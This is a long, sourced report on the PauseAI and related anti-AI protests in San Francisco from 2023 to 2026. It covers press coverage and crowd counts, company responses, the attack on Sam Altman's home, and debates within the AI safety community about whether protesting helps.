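# Reactions to the PauseAI protests in San Francisco: press, AI companies and the AI safety community

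## The protests and how the press covered them

PauseAI is a campaign group that seeks an international pause on building more powerful general AI. Joep Meindertsma founded it in the Netherlands in May 2023, soon after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, signed by Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, among others. The group's main worry is existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent catastrophe of comparable size. San Francisco is an obvious place to protest because OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have their headquarters there. Holly Elmore founded and leads the American branch, PauseAI US, which ran the early rallies in the city.

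Other groups have protested outside the same offices and are easily confused with PauseAI. Sam Kirchner ran a small group called No AGI. He opposed building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a human can, even if it were safe. In 2024 he and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban and uses civil disobedience such as blocking doors. In a November 2025 statement, which a forum post presented alongside WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, PauseAI US said that both men had taken part in PauseAI but started their own group because its leaders would not let them do illegal things like chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. PauseAI US volunteers sign an agreement to obey the law, its organisers turn away signs with blood on them, and one volunteer at each protest is assigned to keep the pavement clear.

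Another group, Stop the AI Race, led by Michaël Trazzi, organised the larger marches of 2026, and PauseAI took part. Elmore has asked for an indefinite global pause, until AGI is safe, but Trazzi's marchers want a conditional one. They want each chief executive to promise publicly to stop developing frontier models (those at or near the most capable level yet built) if every other major developer does the same. A company could make that promise and keep developing them unless its rivals stopped too.

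### The protests

- 20 May 2023, OpenAI. PauseAI's *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* (2023) was the call to this one, and its authors billed it as the first protest in history about AI safety. (PauseAI's own records have a protest at Google DeepMind in London starting a day earlier.) The tone was friendly: the organisers professed "a lot of respect" for OpenAI's work and its staff. Turnout unknown.
- 29 September 2023, Meta. Elmore organised this protest outside the company's San Francisco office, as the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported. Meta was publishing the weights of its models (the numbers that make up a trained AI), and the protesters called this "irreversible proliferation", since nobody can take weights back once they are out. In PauseAI's list of past protests the event carries the note "not officially PauseAI".
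- 12 February 2024, OpenAI. PauseAI US and No AGI held this rally together, with PauseAI US doing most of the organising. VentureBeat reported "dozens" of protesters, on a Monday evening as staff were going home. They wanted OpenAI to stop work towards AGI and to give up the Pentagon as a client. A month earlier the company had deleted a ban on military uses from its usage policy.
- July 2024, a house on Lombard Street with ties to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Five people came, three of them speakers, according to Local News Matters' *Outside purported home of OpenAI's CEO, protesters decry AI risks, urge regulations* (2024). They urged regulation and protection against job losses. Organiser uncertain.
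- Early March 2026, OpenAI. About three dozen people answered a call from QuitGPT, a campaign against OpenAI's new contract with the Pentagon. This was not a PauseAI event.
- 21 March 2026, Anthropic, then OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Stop the AI Race organised the march, PauseAI members joined it and Elmore gave a speech. Published figures run from "dozens" to "nearly 200".
- 11 July 2026, OpenAI, then Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Stop the AI Race again, in a coalition of 13 groups by Trazzi's count. Marchers held up a giant orange "PAUSE AI" banner below OpenAI's offices. Published figures: "hundreds" and "low hundreds".
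- 17 September 2026, a Stop the AI Race rally on the last day of Dreamforce, a technology conference. About two dozen people.
- 20 October 2026, OpenAI. Irreplaceable, a non-profit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and labour unions launched in August, organised this one as part of a walkout across 50 US cities and campuses. About two dozen people came. An organiser from Stop the AI Race spoke, but it was not a PauseAI rally.

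The list has a gap between February 2024 and March 2026, a period for which it is hard to find any dated PauseAI rally in San Francisco. PauseAI's group page on the Effective Altruism Forum lists a past event at an OpenAI building on Florida Street but gives no date, and this may be the February 2024 rally. WIRED reported in 2025 that Stop AI, No AGI and Pause AI had between them demonstrated outside several companies, including Anthropic, but did not specify which group went where. PauseAI may therefore have rallied at Anthropic before 2026, but this is unconfirmed.

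Stop AI and its founders were responsible for most of the events that can be confirmed from those two years. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reported three arrests for trespassing after protesters allegedly refused to leave OpenAI's property. Reichstadter later went thirty days without food outside Anthropic.

### How many people came

There is effectively only one count of attendance at the February 2024 rally. VentureBeat, which interviewed both organisers and photographed them outside OpenAI's office, reported "dozens". Two other outlets also gave "dozens", but The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* was a rewrite that credited VentureBeat, and the opening sentence of Jobs & Hire's *OpenAI Deleted Ban on Military Use of GPT* (2024) is almost word for word the same as VentureBeat's.

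Press reports disagreed about the size of the march on 21 March 2026. Campbell (2026) wrote for local television, in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, that "dozens" had gathered outside Anthropic. Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026), from New Delhi, also reported "dozens". Futurism reported "nearly 200" people outside the same building and repeated Trazzi's claim that this was the biggest AI safety protest in US history. Neither Campbell nor Futurism explained who had counted the crowd.

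*Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, a marcher's account, describes about fifty people celebrating in Dolores Park after a Stop the AI Race march, and about a hundred others who had marched. It is probably about the March protest, since its title echoes Trazzi's claim about that one, but it could be about July's. If it is about March, 150 seems a fair guess for the turnout. "Dozens" isn't strictly false for a crowd of that size, but hardly any reader will picture 150 people on seeing the word.

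The report that described a larger crowd also gave more of its story to the march. Campbell, who wrote of "dozens" of protesters, covered the march in the first half of an item and the White House's new framework for AI law in the second. Futurism, which reported nearly 200 protesters and a national record, gave the march the whole story.

The size of the July crowd is clearer. Four days beforehand, in *Michael Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi expected about 200 people. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026), a photo report for a local news site, used "hundreds" in its headline and first sentence, and "dozens" in the caption to one picture of people with signs. The novelist Robin Sloan, who marched, estimated the crowd in the "low hundreds" in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026). Their rough agreement is some evidence of the crowd's size,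 since Sloan was a supporter and Hunter was there to take photographs, but neither published a count.

Ten weeks later the same organisers drew about two dozen people, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). The timing had looked ideal. Barmann (2026) noted in *Tuesday Morning Topline* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just endorsed slowing the AI race and that OpenAI had just postponed its stock market listing. The drop in turnout probably does not show a collapse in support. Trazzi had called the September march at a few days' notice, for nine o'clock on a Thursday morning. The February 2024 rally was on a Monday evening, and the QuitGPT and Irreplaceable protests were both on Tuesdays; none of the weekday events drew more than dozens. The two marches that seem to have passed a hundred people were both on Saturdays. At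 this scale, the day of the week may explain turnout as much as public feeling does.

### What reporters did with the protests

VentureBeat's report of February 2024 is the best example of plain, neutral coverage. Its reporter asked both organisers what they wanted and what success would look like, and printed their answers at length. Kirchner wanted people to look into whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) instead of AGI, and he feared that people would lose the meaning they get from work. Elmore argued that companies cannot be left to govern themselves. She said that Altman had boasted in June 2023 that OpenAI's board could fire him, but in November "they couldn't fire him", and now the company's rule on military use had failed too. She asked what the point of such policies was if they didn't restrict the company. The article also made clear that PauseAI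 would accept AGI if someone could make it safe and that No AGI would not.

VentureBeat quoted no one from OpenAI and no outside expert, and did not explain what the company was doing for the Pentagon. The Decoder's much shorter rewrite added that the work reportedly concerned cybersecurity, which matters because safety advocates later argued over whether the protest's message had been accurate. The Decoder also ran a photograph of a different PauseAI event and identified it as such in the caption.

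Local television coverage was similar but shorter. Campbell let Trazzi explain the conditional pause and his reason for it. Trazzi said that AI that can automate AI research and improve itself could be a danger to the human race, and that the heads of the companies admit the risk themselves. The other two speakers, an academic from San Jose State University and the state senator Scott Wiener, discussed companies' legal liability and President Trump's approach to regulation. Neither was quoted on whether a pause was a good idea, or on the obvious question of whether rival companies could ever trust each other enough to carry one out.

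Coverage of the September rally was thinner. Torrez wrote that the protesters had come "to express their disapproval of artificial intelligence", but Trazzi's plan was more specific. He wanted to march from OpenAI to Anthropic to City Hall, inviting the companies' employees to join, and to call on the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause on frontier development within the city. The October rally was broader from the start. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) recorded signs such as "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers", and placed the protest in a national campaign for federal legislation.

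Some headlines made the crowds sound bigger than they were. PauseAI's press page labels six items as coverage of the February 2024 rally. In Futurism's headline, protesters "swarm" OpenAI's headquarters. In NewsBytes's, they "surround" the office and call for an "AI boycott", which PauseAI was not asking for. A Jobs & Hire headline described OpenAI as "Swamped with Protesters", but the article begins with the word "Dozens". The other four headlines on PauseAI's page all mention the military or the Pentagon, and none of the six includes the word "pause". The organisers had added the Pentagon to their demands because it was in the news. This got them coverage, but most of the headlines were about defence contracts rather than the group's founding aim of stopping the development of more powerful AI.

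The body text of articles also understated or overstated the demands. Futurism reported that protesters at the march in March 2026 called for "a complete stop to AI development" and asked Amodei to commit to pausing, but it left out the condition that everyone else must stop too. This is a serious omission because the demand depends on that condition. Stopping alone would mean giving competitors the lead, and most people would expect Anthropic to refuse. Republic World kept the word "conditional" in a much shorter summary.

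Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from April 2026, focused instead on how small the March crowd was. It put attendance somewhere between "a few dozen and a couple hundred", mostly men and nearly all white, and joked that they would have fitted comfortably into a couple of the city's commuter train cars. The signs were in-jokes, including one expressing the hope that the companies' chips would "chip and shatter". AI-generated coverage of the march had pictured a protest that hadn't happened but that a stranger would expect to see in San Francisco, with a dense crowd around a pink-haired woman with a megaphone and a banner about saving jobs.

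The AI safety community, meaning the researchers, funders and writers who work on preventing AI catastrophe, had spent years talking to experts and officials in private. Many of its members are effective altruists, who try to work out by careful reasoning how to do the most good, or belong to the neighbouring rationalist movement. Transformer argued that such people had produced a protest that appealed only to them. It wrote that asking chief executives to do something if other chief executives do it too "can only rally so many people", and argued that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would draw crowds. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that talk of extinction among rich technologists was not going to bring hundreds of people to a protest.

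Three months later, hundreds of people joined the July march, although its official demand was as narrow as before. This only partly refutes McCoy. Trazzi quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants would come from "our conspiracy" (a joking reference to the AI safety community) and half from "random anti-data-center-type groups". If that estimate was right, the march grew much as Transformer had recommended, by including people with other grievances.

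Sloan's account points the other way, though. He wrote that he would have stayed at home if the march had been about the diffuse idea of "AI BAD". The demand won him over because it was an actual objective that the companies could conceivably meet, which he thought rare in a protest movement. He had been working with the technology for ten years and did not want to outlaw language models. He argued for a pause because nobody really understands this powerful technology, which deeply affects the economy and people's minds and changes faster than anyone can make sense of it. Businesses and researchers would need decades to absorb what already exists, he wrote, so he wanted development to slow down while people made sense of it. His case did not rest on the risk of extinction. He also enjoyed himself at the march, and wondered who had paid for the marching band.

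Sloan examined whether the protesters' demand made sense and gave reasons for his answer. Most of the professional reporters had not done this, and the news reports generally stated the protesters' argument fairly without assessing it. Sloan's conversion is little evidence of what draws a crowd, because he is only one person, and a novelist who has been interested in language models for a decade is not the ordinary person Transformer meant.

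Platformer's reporter pressed protesters harder than any other, but at a separate protest, the QuitGPT rally in early March 2026. For *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*, the reporter asked people at the rally why they had come. When a climate worker complained about the water that data centres use, the article noted that the common figures are too high, sometimes by orders of magnitude, but that her worry about electricity was sound. A retired teacher pointed to a picture of a humanoid robot on a sign as the kind of thing he feared, and the reporter told him that it was an AI-generated meme. Most of those interviewed used AI regularly, and several were devoted to Claude, though its maker, Anthropic, had recently entered a Pentagon contest for drone swarms. David Krueger, a computer science professor who also spoke at Trazzi's March rally, told the crowd that AI "will kill everybody"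 and told the reporter that he wanted a broad anti-AI coalition, but the reporter left unsure whether the protesters formed one.

By mid-April, the press had a different reason to write about these groups, because someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Goldman's *Fortune* article *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) introduced the two organizations together, as anti-AI groups "facing questions after the attack".

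## How OpenAI, Anthropic and their staff responded

Before the attack on Altman's home, the companies had said almost nothing publicly about the people protesting outside their offices. It is hard to find any comment since then that answers the protesters directly. When reporters asked about the marches of March and July 2026, the companies declined to comment or did not reply. OpenAI also didn't respond to Platformer about the QuitGPT rally, even though it was reportedly renegotiating the Pentagon contract in question that week. It isn't clear whether anyone asked the companies about the early rallies.

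We can infer very little from this silence. Companies often ignore small protests because a comment gives reporters a bigger story. A chief executive who answered Trazzi would also have to either accept a conditional pause or explain publicly why not. The press office would probably behave the same way whether staff privately agreed with the marchers or thought them foolish. Executives did sometimes talk about the protesters' subject. Amodei endorsed a slowdown in September, for example, but Barmann mentioned this as background to the march, not as a response to it.

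Anthropic faced a more awkward protest on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading. The protest was called Ban RSI, where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds its own successor. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) put the crowd at over 100. KQED took Anthropic's view of the technology from the company's website, where Anthropic warns that recursive self-improvement could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". That warning, which was not a reply to the protesters, is fairly close to what they were saying.

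The visible response that day came from the police. In *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, Pho (2026) describes seeing at least four people, including Reichstadter, in handcuffs for blocking the front doors. Officers then formed a wall in front of the entrance while Stop AI members kept pacing around the building with signs.

About a week later, Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reported that he had listed eight conditions and would stop if any one was met. The conditions included a warning that "AI might kill everyone".

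### What protesters asked of staff

The PauseAI US and No AGI rally of February 2024 was aimed at OpenAI's employees as much as at the company. VentureBeat reported that protesters pleaded with engineers to quit their work on advanced AI as people were leaving for the day. At QuitGPT's rally in March 2026, protesters made the same request at a similar time of day. They chanted "Quit your job!" and chalked it on the street while, according to Local News Matters (2026), employees inside were getting ready to finish work. In September, Stop the AI Race made an easier request, inviting employees to join its march.

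Some of the signs at the Ban RSI protest were written for Anthropic's staff. One read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier", and another had a question about what METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had seen, which most passers-by would not have understood. Tadepalli (2026), in *The pro-Anthropic protest*, complained that with such signs the protesters were treating the company as an ally that needed scolding. One speaker cried "shut it down!" and then took the microphone back to explain that this meant only recursive self-improvement. Tadepalli also quoted another writer's report from the protest, in which someone called Hu said of Anthropic's staff, "we actually like these people". Tadepalli thought this friendliness would make the protest look to a reporter like a quarrel between friends. It might also make it easier for an employee to stop and talk, though there is no evidence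 that any did.

There is very little information on how staff reacted. At the QuitGPT rally in March 2026, Platformer's reporter watched a handful of people walk in and out of OpenAI's building, "studiously avoiding eye contact", and assumed they were employees. The rally was about military AI, so this is poor evidence of what staff think about a pause. The marches that PauseAI joined in March and July were on Saturdays, when most staff were presumably at home.

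Former employees have been more visible than current ones. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) listed unnamed former AI lab employees among the marchers in March 2026. KQED named one at the Ban RSI protest, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had publicly resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives". It is hard to find a current employee of either company who has spoken publicly for or against any of these protests under their own name. An employee who joined one would risk their job, so the lack of names is weak evidence of how many sympathise.

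### The lockdown of November 2025

On Friday 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside the office. A message on the company's internal Slack said that a man from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and had been to its offices before. WIRED reported that someone had called the police shortly before 11 am about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices in Mission Bay. In a police scanner recording, an officer or dispatcher alleged that he might have bought weapons. OpenAI's communications team sent staff three pictures of him. A senior member of the security team later wrote that there was no indication of an active threat, but OpenAI told people to take off their badges when leaving and to avoid clothes with its logo. The company did not give WIRED a statement before publication.

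Employees who had received those instructions had a good reason to ignore a crowd with a megaphone less than four months later.

WIRED did not name the man, but Stop AI identified him as its co-founder, Sam Kirchner, who had helped to organise the February 2024 rally as head of No AGI. According to Stop AI's statement, he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's funds, and his remarks renouncing nonviolence made the victim fear that he might get a weapon. The group expelled him, warned the police and later alerted security staff at the major AI companies, though it said it knew of no specific threat. However, Goldman reported that the people who called the police said Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". No attack followed. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing when Goldman wrote in April 2026.

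Stop AI ended its statement with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where someone had posted the statement, called this really inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people feared that the group's co-founder might hurt them.

PauseAI US condemned the threat and said that it had not worked with Stop AI since that group began. Elmore told Goldman about the split, "I kicked them out." The PauseAI US statement gave the date of the rally it had held with Kirchner and said that the event had followed its own rules. Under those rules, organisers turn away bloody signs, consult the authorities and any security staff on site, and ban figurative language that someone could take as a threat. Stop AI, by contrast, announced before one protest at OpenAI that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting down in front of the doors, FOX 11 Los Angeles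 reported.

PauseAI US and Stop AI are separate, but less completely than PauseAI US's statement suggests. Futurism reported that Reichstadter was at the march in March 2026, and Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, told Goldman that her group took part. Elmore also spoke there, but Trazzi's group organised the march, so this doesn't show that PauseAI US worked with Stop AI. Still, an OpenAI employee at the window could have seen both groups in one crowd.

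PauseAI US's caution also has critics on its own side. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, December 2026) described a gap between how urgently AI safety advocates warn of the danger and how open they are to drastic measures.

### The attack on Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within two days police also arrested two people for shooting at the house. They reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama, and Transformer noted that police had released them while the investigation continued.

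PauseAI came into the story because Moreno-Gama had posted on its public server on Discord, a chat service, as "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the crusade against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. PauseAI counted 34 messages over two years, fewer than two a month, and said that none contained an explicit call to violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Campaigners often write such things, though this one sounds sinister now. Elmore said that Moreno-Gama had never held any official role and that PauseAI US organises in other channels.

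PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Stop AI also condemned the attack, and said that Moreno-Gama had joined its online forum some months earlier, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when he heard that it would.

Both groups therefore have a fair answer to the charge that Moreno-Gama was one of theirs. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, made a criticism that applies whether or not he was a member. She accepted that Elmore never advocates violence, but argued that if prominent people keep insisting that extinction is imminent, some young and anxious follower will eventually act on it. After reading Moreno-Gama's Discord posts, she concluded that "AI existential risk" rhetoric had shaped a long process of radicalisation, the NonZero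 Newsletter reported.

This has some merit. The manifesto reportedly warned of human extinction, and some people in the movement have talked recklessly. Transformer recalled that John Sherman, a podcaster who had interviewed Elmore for a documentary, once said on air that people should respond to the AI race by going to the labs to "burn them down". PauseAI US would not have allowed a volunteer to put that sentence on a sign. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that had just hired Sherman, soon parted ways with him. He said that he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut AI development down.

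Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. He thought ignoring their concerns was more dangerous, citing the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to them. Transformer made a related point about climate activists, who have warned of catastrophe for decades without prompting the attacks on oil executives that Weiss-Blatt's theory might predict. Sizemore said that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". These arguments don't establish what motivated one man in April. But the warnings of extinction he had absorbed were available in books and from AI executives as well as from PauseAI, so it is hard to blame a chat server much.

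### Whom Lehane meant

A week after the attack, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made the company's most prominent comment on the public argument over AI. He told the *San Francisco Standard* that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Lehane did not mention PauseAI, Stop AI or any protest in the interview remarks quoted in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026).

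Angelo thought Lehane was talking largely to the AI industry. His article opens with Amodei's warning that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and a similar prediction from Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI. Lehane's complaint about "extreme things that are going to happen" that had not come true fits that reading well, because it applies more naturally to forecasts about jobs than to forecasts of extinction, which few people had dated to 2026. The NonZero Newsletter instead thought he was connecting the attack to "the Doomers", who he said have "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity". In Angelo's fuller version, that phrase is part of a complaint about two extremes, the other being people who promise everyone a beachside home and time to paint watercolours.

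Lehane probably meant both AI doomers and some fellow executives. Most people would call PauseAI's members doomers, so his remark applies to the protesters whether or not he had them in mind. He said that OpenAI and its industry "need to do a much better job" of explaining to people why AI would be good for them, which falls well short of admitting that the companies' own warnings had done any harm. Gizmodo was scathing about this, pointing out that AI executives had used frightening predictions partly as a sales tactic and were now telling everyone to calm down. The complaint is fair, because if alarming talk about AI has consequences, the companies' own alarming talk must have them too.

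### How reports sorted the groups

Goldman's article paired PauseAI and Stop AI in its headline, but the body explained that the two groups had split over breaking the law, that neither counted the suspect as a member, and that PauseAI US is a separate organisation from the original PauseAI. WIRED tied the lockdown to Stop AI, but then listed Stop AI, No AGI and Pause AI together as groups that had demonstrated at AI companies. It went on to mention arrests without saying that PauseAI rejects the tactics that led to them.

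Transformer quoted PauseAI's condemnation, but its article went directly from the protest march in March to the Molotov cocktail attack, and it introduced PauseAI as the group whose American founder had spoken at the march. It argued that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a movement that could channel people's anger. The article thus presents the protest and the attack as parts of one story, although nothing in it shows that Moreno-Gama had any connection with the march.

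The names add to the confusion. Pho's photo caption in November correctly identified Reichstadter as a co-founder of Stop AI, but the group had said in April that it removed him in 2025. The crowd chanted "Stop AI!" as police dragged one protester away from Anthropic's doors, and it is impossible to tell whether the chant was support for the organisation or simply a demand.

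## The argument among AI safety advocates over whether to protest

Some of the most detailed criticism of the protests has come from people who share PauseAI's fears. They argue mostly on the Effective Altruism Forum and the rationalist forum LessWrong, where Elmore often answers them.

### Whether small protests come too early

In *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* ("x-risk" means existential risk), Thane Ruthenis (2025) argued that AI safety advocates should talk to the general public instead of trying to persuade researchers and politicians. PauseAI was already talking to the public, but Ruthenis thought its protests were premature and might do a lot of harm.

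Ruthenis had a simple threshold model in mind. Onlookers at a protest see how many other people share their worry, so more of them come to the next one. The first protest consists of people who will come without any support. The second adds those who will come once they have seen a crowd that size, and so on. Suppose 30 people come unprompted, and the next most willing group won't come until they see 100. Then the second protest also has 30 people, and so does the tenth. If instead 80 people would join a crowd of 30, the second protest has 110, which is enough to bring out everyone who was waiting for 100. With the same first 30 people, the outcome depends on how many others already care, and Ruthenis thought that in early 2025 most of the public had no opinion about AI at all.

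Ruthenis thought a stalled protest could be worse than useless. He based this on research he had summarised, which found that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, and that a failed first attempt makes the second one harder. If people first heard of the danger from "those crazy fringe protestors", better advocates would later find them unimpressed. He also feared that AI companies would pay for articles associating PauseAI with vandals, or that people would think of the Unabomber, who killed people with homemade bombs in a campaign against technology.

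Elmore replied that "small protests are the only way to get to big protests" and that fear of a backfire was baseless. She said that only rationalists would look at PauseAI and think of the Unabomber. When Ruthenis asked whether she had run polls or looked for studies, she said that no great dataset exists and that she was confident in her model of social change. Her answer is weak, but Ruthenis had no data either, even though he had claimed the harm could be massive.

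Someone who runs PauseAI's welcome meetings gave Ruthenis a more useful reply, suggesting that he hand out flyers in a busy place and keep a tally. This person predicted that between a quarter and a half of passers-by would be open to talk of extinction, and that most of the rest would pay more attention to unemployment or deepfakes. They expected people who thought the flyer was in favour of AI to be the most sceptical at first. Ruthenis said this was the sort of information he had wanted. However, these estimates come from one campaigner's experience, and a person with a flyer can explain things that a chanting crowd can't.

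Commenters drew on past protests to argue over whether big protests need small ones first. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had taken part in protests over SOPA, an American bill against online piracy, and over a railway station in his home town in Germany. He remembered no run of small protests before either took off, and thought heavy coverage in the press and on social media usually comes first. Johannes Ackva recognised the station as Stuttgart 21 and pointed out that southern Germany already had a long history of environmental protest.

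Ackva thought a standing group becomes valuable when a shock comes. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, Germany had mass protests because it already had a strong environmental movement, while other countries got the same news and did almost nothing. This seems the most sensible position in the thread, since it doesn't require protests to grow steadily or a crowd to form spontaneously. Habryka accepted that culture and precedent matter, but thought a protest movement that hasn't grown for many months probably won't start growing.

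Elmore's own figures rather supported him. She said that attendance in San Francisco had stayed at about 25 to 40, though PauseAI had added other locations. A stalled cascade would look like that. (Her remark also suggests that PauseAI US held more rallies in the city than the press recorded.)

The marches of 2026 were much bigger, but they don't settle the argument. David Krueger, who spoke at the one in March, wrote afterwards that the marchers seemed to be mostly people who think AI quite likely to kill everyone, and that such people had mostly stayed away from earlier protests, including PauseAI's. He thought virtually all of them had come because they knew someone else who was going. On his account, the early rallies did not produce the March crowd by winning over passers-by. But one of PauseAI's small protests did help motivate the organiser of the bigger marches. Trazzi told Transformer,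 for its November 2025 article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that he had once attended a small, brief PauseAI protest, which frustrated him so much that he wanted to do something harder to ignore. He went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, and a few months later he organised the March protest.

### Whether protest costs inside influence

Most AI safety advocates have tried to gain influence from the inside, by taking jobs at AI companies, giving expert advice and meeting privately with officials. Transformer credited this approach with results including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded, and the British institute that tests new models. People who work this way worry that a noisier movement will make companies and officials less willing to listen to them.

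The head of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, stated the worry most clearly in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026): "If we're seen as advocates, we lose our seat at the table." The post makes a case for lobbying officials, not for marching, and raises the objection in order to answer it. Its author accepted that the concern was real, because officials invite CeSIA to technical and diplomatic meetings partly because it seems serious. But the author argued that different people can do the advising and the advocacy, as they do in older policy fields, and that speaking frankly is now much less damaging than it was. That division of labour depends on outsiders being able to tell advisers from advocates, though, and some reporters had trouble telling PauseAI from Stop AI.

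Elmore was much harsher. The day after the February 2024 rally, she wrote that effective altruists were afraid to go against AI companies and lose "legitimacy", and that many of them cared more about belonging to a tech elite than about what happens to the world. A commenter who had worked at OpenAI agreed and admitted to having struggled with the same lack of courage there. The accusation may well be true of plenty of people, but they could still be right that joining a march would lose them a useful meeting.

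Another commenter urged caution because society may get only one chance at a pause, an idea the commenter took from the researcher Carl Shulman. The commenter argued that using it before AI has begun to speed up AI research would waste it, and that asking too early could alienate people who might support a pause later. Elmore called this "asinine". She argued that people warm to an idea as they get used to it, and that nobody can reliably time a demand. She also said Shulman had told her that his objection was to unilateral pauses, which PauseAI does not advocate.

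Whoever was right in 2024, the case for waiting has weakened since. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thought that AI agents smarter than any living person might arrive within a couple of years. If so, there is little time left to delay a pause.

*You Should Come to The AI Protest* (Mehta, 2026) urged people to join the July march even if they worked at one of the companies on its route, and answered their likely excuses one by one. Mehta thought companies were unlikely to reject applicants for having marched, but accepted that current employees ran some risk of trouble at work because California's legal protections might not help everyone. Mehta gave no examples of what had happened to anyone who had protested, so employees probably should not rely heavily on this assessment.

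Mehta's better argument was that an employee could agree to go only if colleagues went too. If ten of them came, the story would be about employees marching and would not centre on any one person. This is Ruthenis's threshold problem within a single office. Mehta also argued that staff have a credibility that the nurses and artists on the march lack, because they can say that they are building these systems and still want to slow down. There is no public sign that any group of employees took up the offer.

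In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the method behind today's AI), made a more drastic appeal in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He conceded that staff have real reasons to stay, above all their access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. If he is right, the influence that advocates risk losing by protesting isn't worth very much.

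Yoshua Bengio has an interest in the matter, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safe AI, and told his readers that it needed people like them. He didn't ask anyone to march. People can leave an AI company without protesting outside it. Benton, for example, was going to METR to evaluate AI companies' systems.

### The Pentagon message of February 2024

The most bitter dispute was about honesty. Mikhail Samin attended the February 2024 rally outside OpenAI and then accused its organisers of misleading people about the company's work for the Pentagon. Elmore had already corrected one error in her announcement, which had first accused OpenAI of changing its charter, the document that sets out its mission. OpenAI had changed only its usage policy, the rules for people using its services. Elmore wrote that the mistake horrified her. She spent hours tracking down copies, added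 notes to the ones she corrected and told the protesters' group chat.

Samin thought the corrected announcement would still mislead most readers into concluding that OpenAI was helping to fight wars, because it said the company had deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses and then taken the Pentagon as a client. In fact OpenAI was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on open-source cybersecurity tools, and was in talks about preventing suicide among veterans. Its policy still banned using its services to develop weapons or harm anyone. Samin added that the old policy had covered only the public service, so it would never have stopped OpenAI from signing a separate military contract.

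Samin proposed a good test for a protest's message, which is whether people become more or less keen to come as they learn the details. His housemate lost interest after learning them. Three or four pro-Palestinian activists had come because they thought OpenAI's military work might be helping Israel, and they might have stayed at home if they had known what the work was. Samin wanted the effective altruism community to create some mechanism to prevent such cases.

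Elmore replied that the Pentagon was only the rally's "small ask", a topical hook for the press. She had planned the event before the story broke, and the "big ask" was always to pause AI. She said that was all most onlookers would ever know about the message, but the headlines were mostly about the Pentagon. She also said that PauseAI US was not an effective altruist organisation and would not submit to the community's mechanisms. She took Samin's post as an accusation of lying, and it hurt her badly.

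Commenters tried to distinguish misleading people from deceiving them. One, Jason, said that a newcomer who read the flyer and later learned what the work involved would find the flyer significantly misleading and would probably stop listening to the group. He gave no opinion on whether it was deceptive, because that depends on the writer's intent. He also argued that readers who decide both sides are spinning the facts will mostly do nothing, which benefits whichever side has more power.

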